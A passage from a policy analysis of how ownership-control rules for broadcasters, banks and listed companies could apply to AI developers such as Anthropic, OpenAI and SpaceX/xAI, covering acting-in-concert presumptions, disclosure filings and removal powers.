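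Lenders wrote continuing-director clauses to guard against hostile outsiders. The clauses work badly against insiders because insiders often have the old board's approval. The FCC's approach covers a sudden friendly takeover of the board, but neither approach does much about a founder who fills one seat a year.

### A partner who bought out the others

The AM station WABG in Greenwood, Mississippi, is an example of control passing to an insider. Three men acquired the station in 2008 through a company in which each held a third. In 2015 one of them, Bennie Wells, acquired the other two men's interests without the FCC's consent.

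A bank regulator might not have required a notice from Wells, because he already had an approved stake above 25 percent. The FCC required consent because control had passed from three people to one. He would have needed consent even if he had bought out only one partner, though perhaps only by the short form.

Enforcement was much weaker than the rule. The company had not filed the ownership reports due between 2009 and 2017, which might have revealed the change. Two men finally objected in April 2020, when the station applied to renew its license. One of them, Larry Fuss, lacked legal standing to file a formal petition because he was not a competitor, local resident or regular listener, but the FCC's staff considered his complaint informally.

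The case was settled on April 1, 2026, eleven years after the transfer. Wells's company admitted the violations and agreed to follow a compliance plan and pay $1,000 in two installments, an amount that reflected its inability to pay more. The staff found no serious doubt about the company's basic qualifications to hold a license. The company missed another filing within ten days of signing, and in May the FCC renewed its license for only one year, according to the law firm Wiley's *Stations Beware* (2026).

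Other unauthorized transfers have come from family arrangements and internal restructuring. Radio Online's *FCC Approves KCCS Decree Following Unauthorized Transfer* describes a mother in Oregon who gave her stations to her daughter in 2021 without the FCC's consent. Radio Online also reported that licensees of the radio group Max Media paid $15,000 after a series of ownership changes amounted to a transfer of control.

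The consequences can be more serious for a large broadcaster. CommLawCenter (2026) reported in May that the FCC had ordered the owner of more than 80 television stations to apply early to renew all the stations' licenses, during an investigation into unauthorized transfers of control.

### Paramount and the Ellisons

The FCC's review of Paramount, the parent company of CBS, shows how the agency handles a shift in control within a buying group. Skydance Media and its investors planned to buy National Amusements, through which the Redstone family controlled Paramount. The Ellison family would hold about 77.5 percent of the votes in National Amusements, and the investment firm RedBird would hold the other 22.5 percent.

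The FCC accepted the applications in September 2024. In late October the buyers amended them to give all of the Ellison family's votes to David Ellison, Skydance's chief executive and the son of Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison. This changed who held control within the family without changing the family's share. According to the FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025), this counted as a major amendment, so the staff opened a new round of public comments in November.

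A second amendment, on July 16, 2025, gave about 35.5 percent of the family's votes to a company that Larry Ellison controlled through a trust. The FCC called this one minor and approved the deal eight days later. David Ellison still had a majority of the family's votes and was the sole manager of its holding companies, so the FCC considered him still in control.

The amendment changed more than the word "minor" suggests. If the Ellisons' votes are counted separately, David had about 50.0 percent of the votes in National Amusements (64.5 percent of 77.5), his father, Larry, had 27.5 percent, and RedBird had 22.5 percent. Larry also gained the right to designate some of the family's directors. The FCC's conclusion is defensible, since the applicants said he would have no vetoes. But the FCC did not open a new round of public comment on his role, although it had done so after the earlier change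 within the family.

### The Murdoch trust

In September 2025, Rupert Murdoch's family rearranged its control of Fox Corporation, which also owns television stations. Murdoch's irrevocable trust would have given four of his children equal votes after his death. He tried to change it to give his son Lachlan control, and the legal fight ended in a settlement in Lachlan's favor, according to Lichtenberg (2025). His children Prudence, Elisabeth and James gave up their interests for $1.1 billion each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Murdoch’s $3.3 Billion Succession Deal Hands Lachlan Control* (2025).

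A family company called LGC Holdco bought about 34.3 million of Fox's voting shares from the three siblings' trusts on September 10, bringing its holding to about 85.4 million (LGC Holdco's *Fox Corp Director's Dealing 2025* (2025)). That is a little over a third of Fox's voting stock. A single managing director, whom Lachlan Murdoch can appoint and replace, decides how to vote the shares. Fox Corporation (2025) announced that voting control over them would "rest solely with Lachlan Murdoch" until 2050.

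The FCC does not appear to have issued a public order on the settlement. The family may have used a short form, which attracts little attention, or decided that it needed no consent. Nobody acquired half of Fox's votes, and Lachlan already ran the company, so it is reasonable to argue that nothing substantial changed. The opposite argument is that one person now has a long-term hold on a block of votes that four siblings would have shared.

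Past practice does not settle the question:

- In 2006 the FCC approved a transfer of Fox's stations from Rupert Murdoch himself to Fox Entertainment Group (FCC's *K. Rupert Murdoch (Transferor) and Fox Entertainment Group (Transferree)* (2006)). The FCC's record for a Detroit station shows that the application was not pro forma, although Murdoch ran the group's parent company.
- In 2019, when Fox became a separate listed company, the preparatory steps counted as pro forma, because they would not change who ultimately owned the stations (Twenty-First Century Fox's *DESCRIPTION OF PRO FORMA TRANSACTIONS* (2019)).
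- In May 2024 the FCC (2024) listed an approved transfer of a San Francisco station in which one Redstone family trust was both the old and the new controller. Presumably something had changed inside the trust.

The last example suggests that the FCC can require an application for a change within a family trust. The Murdoch trust had also filed ownership reports with the FCC for a Fox station in 2021 and 2023.

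### What the FCC's flexibility costs

The FCC's approach covers much more than a percentage threshold does, but it is harder to predict. The Commission said in 1998 that no "bright-line" test separates substantial changes from others. Companies must classify their own transactions, and the FCC can later disagree. It gave Storer's shareholders two different answers within a month. A bank's shareholders can usually work out from the share count whether they need to file, as Berkshire Hathaway did with Wells Fargo, but an exact threshold also makes it easy to stay just below it.

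This uncertainty would probably be worse for AI developers at first. The FCC's lawyers can draw on decades of decisions, whereas a new regulator would have none. Someone with Mira Murati's reported board votes would clearly have control. It would be harder to say whether a cloud supplier or an influential chief scientist did.

The Paramount case also raised concerns about political influence on the FCC's decisions. On July 1, 2025, while the FCC was reviewing the deal, Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit by President Trump over the editing of a "60 Minutes" interview, according to CBS News' *FCC approves paramount-Skydance merger* (2025). Paramount had told the court that the suit had no merit. Fortune (2025) reported that critics called the settlement a veiled bribe. In its order, the FCC described the lawsuit as unrelated to its review, and the timing alone does not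 prove a connection.

The order is better evidence of political influence, because it counted Skydance's commitment to "fair, unbiased, and fact-based reporting" among the deal's public benefits. The FCC thus approved a change of control partly because of what the new owner promised about its news coverage. In the FCC (2025) announcement, Brendan Carr, whom Trump had appointed chairman, welcomed Skydance's promise of significant changes at CBS. Fortune reported that Skydance also said it would hire an ombudsman to review complaints.

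The FCC's leverage came mainly from its broad public-interest standard rather than from its test for control. The standard let officials consider almost anything about the buyer's plans, while a simple 50 percent threshold for control would also have required a review of the Paramount deal. A bank regulator, by contrast, can refuse a purchase only on one of six listed grounds, none of which concerns what the buyer might say.

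The FCC also has discretion over who makes the decision. In March 2026 its staff, rather than the commissioners, approved Nexstar's takeover of the broadcaster TEGNA, which created the largest television station group in history. Vermont Broadcasters' *This Week at the FCC* (2026) reports that Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, objected that a deal of that size needed a vote of the full Commission. They pointed out that Carr had opposed leaving earlier cases to the staff.

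A flexible test of control adds a political risk, because officials can decide how much public scrutiny a transfer gets by choosing between the long form and the short form. The Paramount deal was before the FCC for more than ten months, while the Murdoch settlement, under the same chairman, received no visible review. The difference may be legitimate, since Paramount was changing hands and Fox was staying with the son who already ran it. But without a published decision, outsiders cannot tell whether the FCC applied its test to the Murdoch settlement or never considered the question.

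## Whose holdings should be counted together?

The Ellison family has 77.5 percent of the votes in Paramount's parent if the FCC counts the family as one holder, but David Ellison alone has only about half. Any rule with a percentage threshold has to specify whose holdings are counted together, because several people can control a company together even if none could alone. Eight shareholders with 7 percent each have 56 percent of the votes. If they always vote together, they can replace every director, yet each of them is below the 10 percent at which American bank regulators begin to presume control.

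A buyer could avoid review by splitting a purchase among relatives and friends. But a rule that counts too many holdings together would catch shareholders who merely happen to agree. Regulators mostly presume that certain people, such as spouses, act in concert, and require evidence that anyone else does.

### The bank presumptions

Regulation Y, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines acting in concert as "knowing participation in a joint activity or parallel action" toward the common goal of acquiring control of a bank. The participants don't need an express agreement. The Federal Reserve Board presumes that the following act in concert:

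- an individual and their immediate family;
- a company and its controlling shareholder, partner, trustee or manager, if both own voting shares in the bank;
- companies under common control;
- parties to any agreement, understanding or other arrangement about acquiring, voting or transferring control of the bank's voting shares;
- people who file jointly as shareholders under certain securities laws;
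- a trustee and the trust.

Immediate family includes grandparents, stepchildren and in-laws, but not cousins or unmarried partners. Anyone can try to rebut a presumption in writing or, if the Board thinks it appropriate, at an informal conference. A founder's spouse who votes independently therefore has to show it, but the Board needs some evidence before it can count a friend's holdings with the founder's.

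Regulation Y is weaker when existing shareholders form an alliance. Suppose two holders with 14 and 12 percent of a bank agree to vote together. They now have 26 percent between them, but neither has acquired any new shares, so they may not have to file a notice until one of them buys more.

### Groups under American securities law

Section 13(d)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act treats people who act as a "group for the purpose of acquiring, holding, or disposing of securities" as one person. A person or group with more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares must disclose the holding to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Holders who might influence control generally file the longer Schedule 13D, which covers their plans and the source of their money, while passive investors can file the shorter Schedule 13G. The Commission does not approve or reject the holder.

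According to the SEC's (2017) staff interpretations of these rules, last updated in November 2026, shareholders who agree to vote for each other's director candidates have formed a group, and the law treats the group as having acquired all its members' shares. The two holders with 14 and 12 percent would therefore have to report their alliance even though neither had bought more shares. A rule for AI developers could borrow this idea, because the alliance itself triggers the duty to report.

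When relatives hold shares, the staff look at who actually decides how to vote or sell them. They do not presume that relatives act together, and marriage alone does not make one spouse count as the owner of the other's shares.

In 2023 the SEC dropped a proposed rule on when people "act as" a group and issued guidance instead, in *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023). Under the guidance, investors can form a group without an express agreement, but similar conduct by two investors is not conclusive. There must at least be signs of a common purpose, such as an informal arrangement or coordination (JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rules*). The SEC also dropped a proposal that would have made someone a group member simply for buying shares after learning that another investor was about to file a Schedule 13D (Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Adopts Rule Amendments to Beneficial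 Ownership Reporting* (2023)).

The leading modern case concerned two hedge funds, The Children's Investment Fund and 3G Capital, which campaigned in 2008 to elect directors at the railroad company CSX. Much of The Children's Investment Fund's stake consisted of swaps, contracts that track a share's price without giving their holder votes. Lewis Kaplan, a federal judge in New York, inferred from the funds' contacts and trading that they had formed a group, which they had not disclosed in time. He let them vote their shares anyway, and some of their candidates joined the board. In 2011 the appeals court told Kaplan to reconsider whether the funds had formed a group, because he had not specifically found that they had combined to acquire shares they owned outright.

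A court can therefore infer coordination from circumstances, but it has to connect that coordination to actual shares. The SEC's staff took a similar position on swaps in July 2026. It said that an ordinary cash-settled swap does not make its holder an owner of the shares, but a holder who uses the swap to tell the other party how to vote may count as an owner.

### Concert parties in the UK

The UK's Takeover Code covers people who cooperate, formally or informally, to "obtain or consolidate control" of a company. Regulation Y refers only to acquiring control, so the Code's wording fits insiders better.

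The Takeover Panel's *Presumptions of the definition of “acting in concert” and related matters* (2022) lists ten presumptions. They group a person with their close relatives and related trusts, and group companies that are under common control. Under these presumptions, 30 percent of the votes is enough for control.

Another presumption groups together shareholders of a private company who keep shares when it lists. Read literally, it would put a founder, an early employee and a pension fund in one group. The Takeover Panel's *RS 2022/2* (2022) explains that the Panel accepts a rebuttal if the shareholders have no common interest and will continue to act independently. The Panel may be willing to exclude small holders, passive investors with no role in daily management, employees who are not founders, and people whose relationship has broken down. Founders and any core group that keeps influence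 over the company are unlikely to rebut the presumption.

The Panel starts by assuming that a newly listed company's founders are working together, which reverses the usual position of insiders. The bank rules, by contrast, largely exempt a bank's original controllers from later notices. Since February 2026, a newly listed company has also had to name any controlling shareholders and their concert parties in its listing document, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Public M&A Monthly Activity Update December 2025* (2026).

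The Panel can also link people who invest separately. In October 2014 the businessman Dave King led a group that offered funding to the football club Glasgow Rangers. CMS's *Acting in concert revisited* (2017) explains that the Panel considered the participants to be acting in concert. King disputed this but lost. He and three other investors soon bought shares, and the Panel counted their holdings together. The total exceeded 30 percent, although none of them held that much alone, so the Panel ordered King to bid for the rest.

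### One founder under three rules

Suppose a founder holds 14 percent of a listed company with one vote per share. Her spouse holds 4 percent, a family trust of which she is trustee holds 5 percent, and an investor who usually supports her holds 6 percent. This example leaves out the bank rules' exemptions for existing controllers.

| | Regulation Y | Section 13(d) | Takeover Code |
|---|---|---|---|
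| Spouse, 4% | Presumed | Not by marriage alone | Presumed |
| Family trust, 5% | Presumed | Yes, if she controls its votes | Presumed |
| Ally, 6% | Only with evidence | Only with evidence | Presumed if a shareholder before the listing, otherwise only with evidence |
| Total without the ally | 23% | 19% | 23% |
| Total with the ally | 29% | 25% | 29% |
| Main threshold | 25% | 5% | 30% |

Under Regulation Y, the ally's shares count with the founder's if the two have an arrangement about voting or acquiring shares, or knowingly work toward control together. Liking the founder or tending to vote as she does is not enough. At 23 percent, the founder could still argue that her family does not control the bank. Adding the ally's shares would bring the group to 29 percent, over the 25 percent line, where the Board no longer accepts that argument.

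Section 13(d) also does not count the ally's shares with the founder's unless there are signs of coordination. Both must disclose their stakes anyway, since each holds more than 5 percent. If they were counted as a group, the public would mainly learn that they were working together.

The Takeover Code probably counts the ally's shares with those of the founder and her family if he held them before the company listed, unless he can show that he is a passive investor. If he bought them on the market afterwards, the Panel would need evidence of an understanding. Even with his shares, the group has only 29 percent, so nobody has to bid for the company. But if any of the four bought another 1 percent, the group would reach 30 percent and would normally have to make an offer to all other shareholders. If the ally's shares did not count, the founder and her family could buy almost 7 percent more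 before reaching 30 percent.

### Anthropic's seven co-founders

The seven Anthropic founders who share its Class F vote are an easy case under the bank rules. They belong to a company formed to cast that vote, and the rules presume that people with a voting agreement act together. Dario and Daniela Amodei would be counted together even without an agreement, because they are brother and sister.

Counting the seven founders together also adds their Class A shares, about 240 million each. Excluding Amazon's and Google's non-voting stock, there are at most about 13 billion Class A shares, so each founder has just under 2 percent and the seven have about 13 percent. That raises their share of general votes by roughly 6.4 points, from the 50.1 percent they hold through Class F to about 56.5 percent.

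Section 13(d) is less straightforward. No founder holds 5 percent of Class A alone, so these holdings need a filing only if the founders are a group. Their agreement about the Class F share is strong evidence of cooperation, but after the CSX ruling they could argue that it does not cover how they vote or sell their Class A shares. An agreement to vote those shares together would make the founders a group. A consistent record of coordinated voting and sales might also be enough, but seven colleagues independently supporting the same board would not be.

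The rules would treat Benjamin Mann, the co-founder who is not a member of the LLC, differently. Regulation Y would not presume that he acts with the others unless he had some arrangement with them about his shares. If Anthropic had listed in London, the Takeover Panel would have presumed that he did act with them, and he might have struggled to rebut that if the Panel regarded him as a founder.

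Counting the founders as one controller can also hide changes among them. Regulation Y's exemption for approved holders also covers "persons acting in concert". If a regulator approved all seven as a group and four later left, the remaining three might need no new review, although each would have far more influence. The Takeover Code partly addresses this. When one member of a concert party buys shares from another, the Panel considers whether the group's leader has changed or the balance within it has shifted significantly, and can require an offer. A rule for AI developers would need a similar test that also applies when members leave.

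### Investors in several of Musk's companies

Counting allies' shares would make little difference at SpaceX, where Elon Musk has about 82 percent of the votes, but it could at Tesla, where he owned about 19 percent in December 2026. If Tesla were a bank, the Federal Reserve Board would presume that Musk acted in concert with his brother and would count his brother's shares too. Allied investors with another 6 percent of Tesla could then be enough to take the total past 25 percent.

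Owning shares in several of Musk's companies does not by itself make an investor part of his group under any of the three rules. Funds such as Valor, DFJ Growth and Gigafund invested in xAI and received SpaceX shares when the companies merged. In a November 2026 interpretation, the SEC's staff said that investors do not become a group just by negotiating a financing jointly, even if they use the same lawyer. Each must decide independently whether to invest, and the terms must not require them to act together.

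Better evidence would be an agreement to vote Tesla shares as Musk wished, or a promise of access to a SpaceX funding round in return for support at Tesla. There does not appear to be a public agreement of this kind. The SEC's staff treat shareholders as a group if they jointly hire an adviser to press a company to change a share offering. Funds that jointly hired an adviser to push Tesla's board toward a merger with SpaceX might therefore count as a group with each other, but a regulator would still need evidence linking them to Musk.

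Valor leases equipment to xAI, and Antonio Gracias sits on SpaceX's board. These ties would make it harder for Valor to present itself to the Takeover Panel as a passive investor, but they do not show that Valor has agreed to vote with Musk.

Regulation Y would presume that Musk and Tesla act in concert, whether or not he controls Tesla, because he is its chief executive and both own SpaceX shares. Counting their shares together would make little difference, since Tesla's 19 million SpaceX shares carry about 0.03 percent of the votes.

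### Do group rules deter ordinary cooperation?

The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Request for Revised Guidance for Determining “Group” Status of Investors* (2026) argues that the SEC's 2023 guidance discourages shareholders from talking to each other. A passive fund in a group with an activist investor must file the longer Schedule 13D, even if the activist owns very little. The guidance says conversations are not enough "alone and without more" to form a group, but the committee says it is unclear what "more" means. If an index fund agrees with an activist's criticism of a director and votes against him for its own reasons, someone might cite the matching votes as evidence of a group. The committee says many funds now only listen in these conversations, and it wants group status to require an agreement to act together.

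Some evidence supports this concern. Mayer Brown's *New Schedule 13D and 13G CFIs Aim to Clarify the Impact* (2026) reports that investors pulled back from meeting companies after the SEC tightened its guidance in February 2025 on who may use the short form. They later adjusted by providing agendas in advance and giving disclaimers about the purpose of conversations, which suggests that some of the effect was temporary. The evidence is only indirect, because that guidance did not address group status. Some of the committee's members come from the finance industry, which would benefit from a looser rule, but its examples are plausible.

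The problem would be worse under a control review, because a fund that joined a group by accident would face an investigation of its managers' finances and integrity, not just a longer form. Many funds would avoid talking to other shareholders about an AI developer, which would mainly benefit the founder.

But a test based on agreement is a poor way to identify insiders who act together. The committee's proposal would require "documented evidence of a meeting of the minds" before treating parallel conduct as an implicit agreement, and founders who have worked together for years may never need to write an agreement down. A sensible rule would presume that founders, their families and the entities they run act in concert, and would require evidence of a plan to gain or keep control before counting an outside investor with them. The Takeover Code already does something like this. The Panel does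 not normally treat shareholders as a concert party just because they vote together on one resolution, but it generally does if they jointly demand a vote to take control of the board.

Shareholders who cooperate to remove a founder would also be seeking control, so a rule requiring prior approval could delay them for months while the founder stayed in charge. The FCC's short form for Storer's challengers suggests a compromise. Officials could quickly check the proposed directors and review the shareholders backing them only if one of those shareholders would end up in control.

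## What can regulators see of who controls an AI developer?

The Federal Reserve could review Berkshire Hathaway's stake in Wells Fargo because Berkshire reported it and anyone could check the percentage against the bank's published share count. A private AI developer publishes no share count, and its founders usually don't disclose their agreements with each other or with investors. Unless officials had another source of information, a rule covering voting pacts or board changes would depend on founders to report them.

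### What a private company must reveal

No American agency receives a full account of who controls a private company, however large. Anthropic was still private in May 2026, when a funding round valued it at $965 billion. Four kinds of filing each give partial information about who controls such a company.

| Filing | Who receives it | What it contains | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | The state, which sells copies | Share classes, their votes, and how directors are chosen | Who holds the shares, and any side agreements |
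| Form D | The SEC, which publishes it | Directors, executives and the amount raised | Investors' names and votes |
| Premerger filing | The FTC and Justice Department, in confidence | One acquisition and the parties to it | Control gained without an acquisition |
| Beneficial-ownership report | The Treasury, in confidence | Nothing from US companies since March 2025 | Everything about them |

The charter is the most useful of the four, but it can depend on documents that nobody has to file. Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* shows that one way to change the trust's powers in 2024 depended on the votes of "Founders", whom the charter defined only by reference to a voting agreement that outsiders could not read. Stein-Perlman therefore knew the voting threshold but not whose votes counted toward it. According to loops, earlier versions of the charter also required special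 approval for matters listed in a secret agreement.

Companies that raise money privately under the SEC's most common exemption file Form D within 15 days of the first sale. The form gives the number of investors but not their names. Until the SEC revised it in 2008, companies had to name anyone who held 10 percent or more of a class of shares. The form still lists directors, but not how many votes each of them casts, so it would not reveal an arrangement like the one reported for Mira Murati.

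Premerger filings give officials more detail, but outsiders usually see only the parties' names, and only when the agencies end a waiting period early.

### The Treasury's ownership reports

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 came closest to a general register of who controls American companies. It required most small companies to tell the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, FinCEN, who owned at least 25 percent of them or exercised "substantial control". The control test covered senior officers, people who could appoint or remove a majority of the board, and people with substantial influence over important decisions, including by contract. It would have been quite well suited to identifying people who gained control without buying shares.

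The Treasury exempted US companies from beneficial ownership reporting in an interim rule in March 2025. The permanent exemption took effect on August 14, 2026, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues' *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (2026). The Treasury also announced, in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), that FinCEN would delete the information US persons had already reported. Only certain foreign companies registered to do business in a US state must still report, and they can leave out their American owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

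This matters less for large AI developers, because the Act had always exempted listed companies, and also companies with more than 20 full-time American employees, an office in the country and over $5 million in American sales. Anthropic and OpenAI would have qualified for the second exemption long ago. The Act would have covered some young developers that had raised billions but sold little, and it might have covered the companies through which founders hold their votes. Founder LLC, for instance, exists to cast the vote of one Anthropic share and presumably has few employees or sales, so under the old rule it would probably have had to name the people who control it.

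### What Anthropic's listing revealed

Anthropic gave the SEC a draft of its listing documents months before the public could read them. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, reported the draft filing on June 1, and the public version followed on October 26. In between, the founders' plan for voting control became public through unnamed sources and a leaked copy. On October 7, loops noted that the trust agreement, the voting agreement and the investors' rights agreement were all still unpublished, although the trust was by then three years old.

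The October filing came with 33 exhibits, including the trust and founder agreements, an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement. Rijo reported that two charities that own Anthropic shares had given Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies, which let him vote those shares. This arrangement would not have shown up in the charter or a list of shareholders, so anyone who counted votes by registered owner would have credited those votes to the charities.

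A shareholder list would also have understated Amazon's stake, because part of it came from notes that converted into shares when Anthropic listed, according to Zinner. Anthropic redacted several conversion prices in the exhibits, along with chip prices and the revenue targets that some of Google's funding depends on. SEC rules let companies redact information that they treat as confidential and that is not material to investors. The conversion prices probably matter little for control at Anthropic, since its business partners generally hold non-voting stock, but they could determine who gets a majority at a company whose notes convert into voting shares.

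Anthropic (2026) announced that the SEC declared the registration effective on November 18. By then the public had had 23 days to read the agreements. The SEC's staff had longer, but they were checking what investors were told, not whether the founders were fit.

As a listed company, Anthropic will also have to disclose its directors' and top executives' shares in an annual proxy statement, along with those of anyone known to own more than 5 percent of a voting class. It will have to report a change in control, a new director or a charter amendment within four business days. A change inside Founder LLC might still go unnoticed for a while. If a co-founder who was neither a director nor a top executive left the LLC, the rules on reporting directors and officers would not apply, and Anthropic would have to decide whether the departure mattered enough to report.

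### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX disclosed much more about Musk's control when it sought money from the public. Only the prospectus for its June listing set out his exact voting power, the terms of his ten-vote share awards and xAI's leases with a director's investment firm. The listing raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If SpaceX had raised the same sum privately, it could have kept most of these details confidential.

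OpenAI does not appear to have published listing documents by early December 2026. It could already have given the SEC a draft, since a company that files confidentially does not have to announce it. For now, outsiders depend heavily on OpenAI's control by a charity for information. The OpenAI Foundation must make its annual tax return public, including the names of its directors, and the attorneys general published the conditions they negotiated. These sources show the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's, but not a full cap table or any private agreements between OpenAI's investors and its executives.

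### Do AI laws ask who owns the developer?

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act includes an ownership provision. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The ownership provision covers only "large" developers, which the amendment defines by revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

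Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law requires large frontier developers to disclose certain owners (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator. A private company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, and everyone who did so in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50 percent or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the reported information changes materially.

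The threshold for listed companies is presumably higher because the SEC already publishes their large holders. The section refers to an "interest" in the developer without saying whether that means votes or a share of the profits, and founders' shares of the two differ widely.

| Developer | Threshold | Probable contents of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | The Foundation and the largest investors |
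| Anthropic | 50% | Founder LLC if votes count, otherwise nobody |
| xAI, owned by SpaceX | 50% | SpaceX, and Musk if votes count |
| Meta | 50% | Zuckerberg if votes count, otherwise nobody |

Even OpenAI's statement could omit the Foundation's power to choose the company's board. If Anthropic had stayed private with the same shareholdings, the 5 percent threshold would have required it to list Amazon and Google, which have no general votes, but not its co-founders, who each own about 1.3 percent.

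Section 1428 does not let the office reject an owner. A developer that does not file, or does not correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day in addition to any assessment it owes. That comes to $365,000 a year. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every three minutes in the third quarter of 2026, based on the $16.8 billion Mowshowitz reported. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, but it is unclear whether the list will include their owners.

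California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has no equivalent of section 1428. Davis Polk notes that both states require large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and address critical safety incidents. To decide whether a developer is large, SB 53 adds the revenue of any company that controls the developer or shares a controller with it. A developer may therefore have to work out who controls it to know which duties apply, but it does not have to report this to California.

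The EU's AI Act doesn't require developers to disclose who owns them either. Article 53 requires the makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, and Annex XI lists its contents, such as the model's architecture, training process and energy use. Article 55 adds duties on testing, incidents and cybersecurity for the most capable models. The European Commission can request further information under Article 91, but only what it needs to assess compliance with the Act.

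### What bank supervisors receive

American bank supervisors receive regular reports whether or not anyone has bought shares. Bank holding companies file an annual report, the FR Y-6, within 90 days of the end of their fiscal year, listing the holders of 5 percent or more of their voting shares. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Structure Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements for Domestic and Foreign Banking Organizations* (2024), the report also covers the business interests of principal shareholders, directors and executives, because these can reveal conflicts of interest or one person's control of several banks. The Board says it cannot get this information elsewhere.

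A second report, the FR Y-10, is due within 30 days of certain changes to a company's structure or investments. In 2022 the Federal Reserve processed 13,261 FR Y-10 reports from 3,790 institutions.

An FR Y-6 for AI developers would have shown supervisors some facts that came out late or by chance. OpenAI would have had to report Sam Altman's stake in Helion Energy, and SpaceX, before it listed, would have had to report Antonio Gracias's role at Valor. But the form mainly covers shares and positions, so it could miss a founder's vetoes or a director's extra votes. A version for AI developers would also need to cover who can appoint directors, and require copies of any voting agreements, proxies and trust agreements.

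### What would similar reports cost?

The Board estimates that each report takes 2.5 hours to prepare, plus half an hour of record-keeping. A typical bank holding company files one FR Y-6 and an average of 3.5 FR Y-10s a year, which takes 13.5 hours in total. The Board assumes that clerks, financial managers, lawyers and chief executives share the work at an average of $69.85 an hour, so the annual cost is about $943.

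Anthropic might file a little more often. Between April and October 2026 it had at least five changes that an AI version might cover: two new trustees, a new director, a director's resignation and a charter amendment. Five event reports and an annual one would take 18 hours and cost about $1,260 at the Board's rates.

That is surely too low, because about two-thirds of FR Y-6 filers are small institutions with simpler ownership, and the Board valued a lawyer's time at $85 an hour in its estimate. But even if the reports took Anthropic 100 times as long and it paid outside lawyers $1,500 an hour for all of the work, they would cost $2.7 million a year, or about 21 minutes of its third-quarter revenue.

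The government's costs would be less comparable to those for banks. The Federal Reserve spends about $3.6 million a year on these bank reports, or less than $1,000 per institution. An agency that supervised ten AI developers would need staff who could interpret a trust agreement, and it would spread their salaries over far fewer companies. New York plans to recover its office's costs from the developers it covers.

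Developers may worry more about confidentiality than about paperwork. Funding terms are commercially sensitive, and publishing a founder's holdings could put the founder at risk. The Federal Reserve generally favors disclosing principal shareholders' names, but it has kept some confidential when there was evidence of a threat to someone's safety. In 2024 a member of the public asked it to stop allowing requests for such confidentiality and to put every FR Y-6 report in one national database. The Federal Reserve kept allowing the requests and said it would consider the database in future upgrades.

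Confidential reports would protect founders, but outsiders could not check them for omissions. Outsiders were the first to object to the unreported transfer at the radio station WABG.

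## Can a regulator remove a controller who turns out to be unfit?

A regulator could learn from ownership reports who controls an AI developer, but the reports would not help much if that person then proved dishonest or reckless. Change-in-control review would not help either if the regulator had already approved that person or had never examined them. Some regulators have a separate power to act against people who are already in charge.

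### What American bank regulators must prove

Section 1818(e) of Title 12 of the U.S. Code lets a bank's supervising agency remove someone from office at the bank and bar them from the whole banking industry. It applies to any "institution-affiliated party", which according to the OCC (2026) includes directors, officers, employees and controlling shareholders. It therefore covers a controlling founder who has held the same shares since the bank opened and has never had to file a notice about them.

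Under the text in govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, the agency must establish misconduct, an effect and culpability:

- The person broke a law, a final order, or a written condition or agreement with the agency; took part in an unsafe or unsound practice; or breached a fiduciary duty, meaning the loyalty and care they owed the bank.
- As a result, the bank suffered or will probably suffer a loss or other damage, its depositors' interests suffered or could have suffered, or the person gained something.
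- The conduct involved personal dishonesty, or showed "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety or soundness.

A regulator cannot remove a controller solely for an expensive mistake made in good faith, or for a lie that could not have hurt anyone and did not benefit the liar. The conduct that justifies removal can have happened at another bank or in another kind of business, according to the FDIC's enforcement manual.

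The agency starts a case by serving a notice that states the facts and sets a hearing date, normally 30 to 60 days later. Anyone who does not appear counts as having consented. An administrative law judge hears the evidence, but the agency that brought the charges makes the final decision. The person then has 30 days to ask a federal appeals court to overturn it.

The agency can also suspend someone as soon as it serves the notice, if it decides that this is necessary to protect the bank or its depositors. The suspended person has ten days to ask a federal district court for a stay. The FDIC's manual reserves suspension for extreme cases, such as an immediate threat to a bank. A separate provision lets an agency suspend people who face criminal charges involving dishonesty if their continued involvement might threaten depositors or public confidence.

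### Whom the agencies remove

The OCC's *Key Data & Statistics* lists 40 removal or prohibition orders among 90 enforcement actions in the fiscal year ending September 2025. That year the OCC received eight change-in-control notices, approved six and denied none. It therefore barred people from banking much more often than it turned buyers away, although some unsuitable buyers probably withdrew or never filed. The FDIC (2025) listed five prohibition orders for October 2025, four of them concerning Truist Bank, and Orrick's *FDIC publishes November 2025 enforcement actions* (2026) reports two more for the next month.

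These counts do not show how senior the people were. *The Banker Removal Power* (Lin and Menand, 2022) has the best evidence on that, drawn from 190 orders that the Federal Reserve issued between 1989 and 2019 against people connected with domestic banks.

| Years | Orders | Senior executives and directors | Lower-level staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–1998 | 67 | 52% | 22% |
| 1999–2008 | 55 | 22% | 75% |
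| 2009–2019 | 68 | 25% | 75% |

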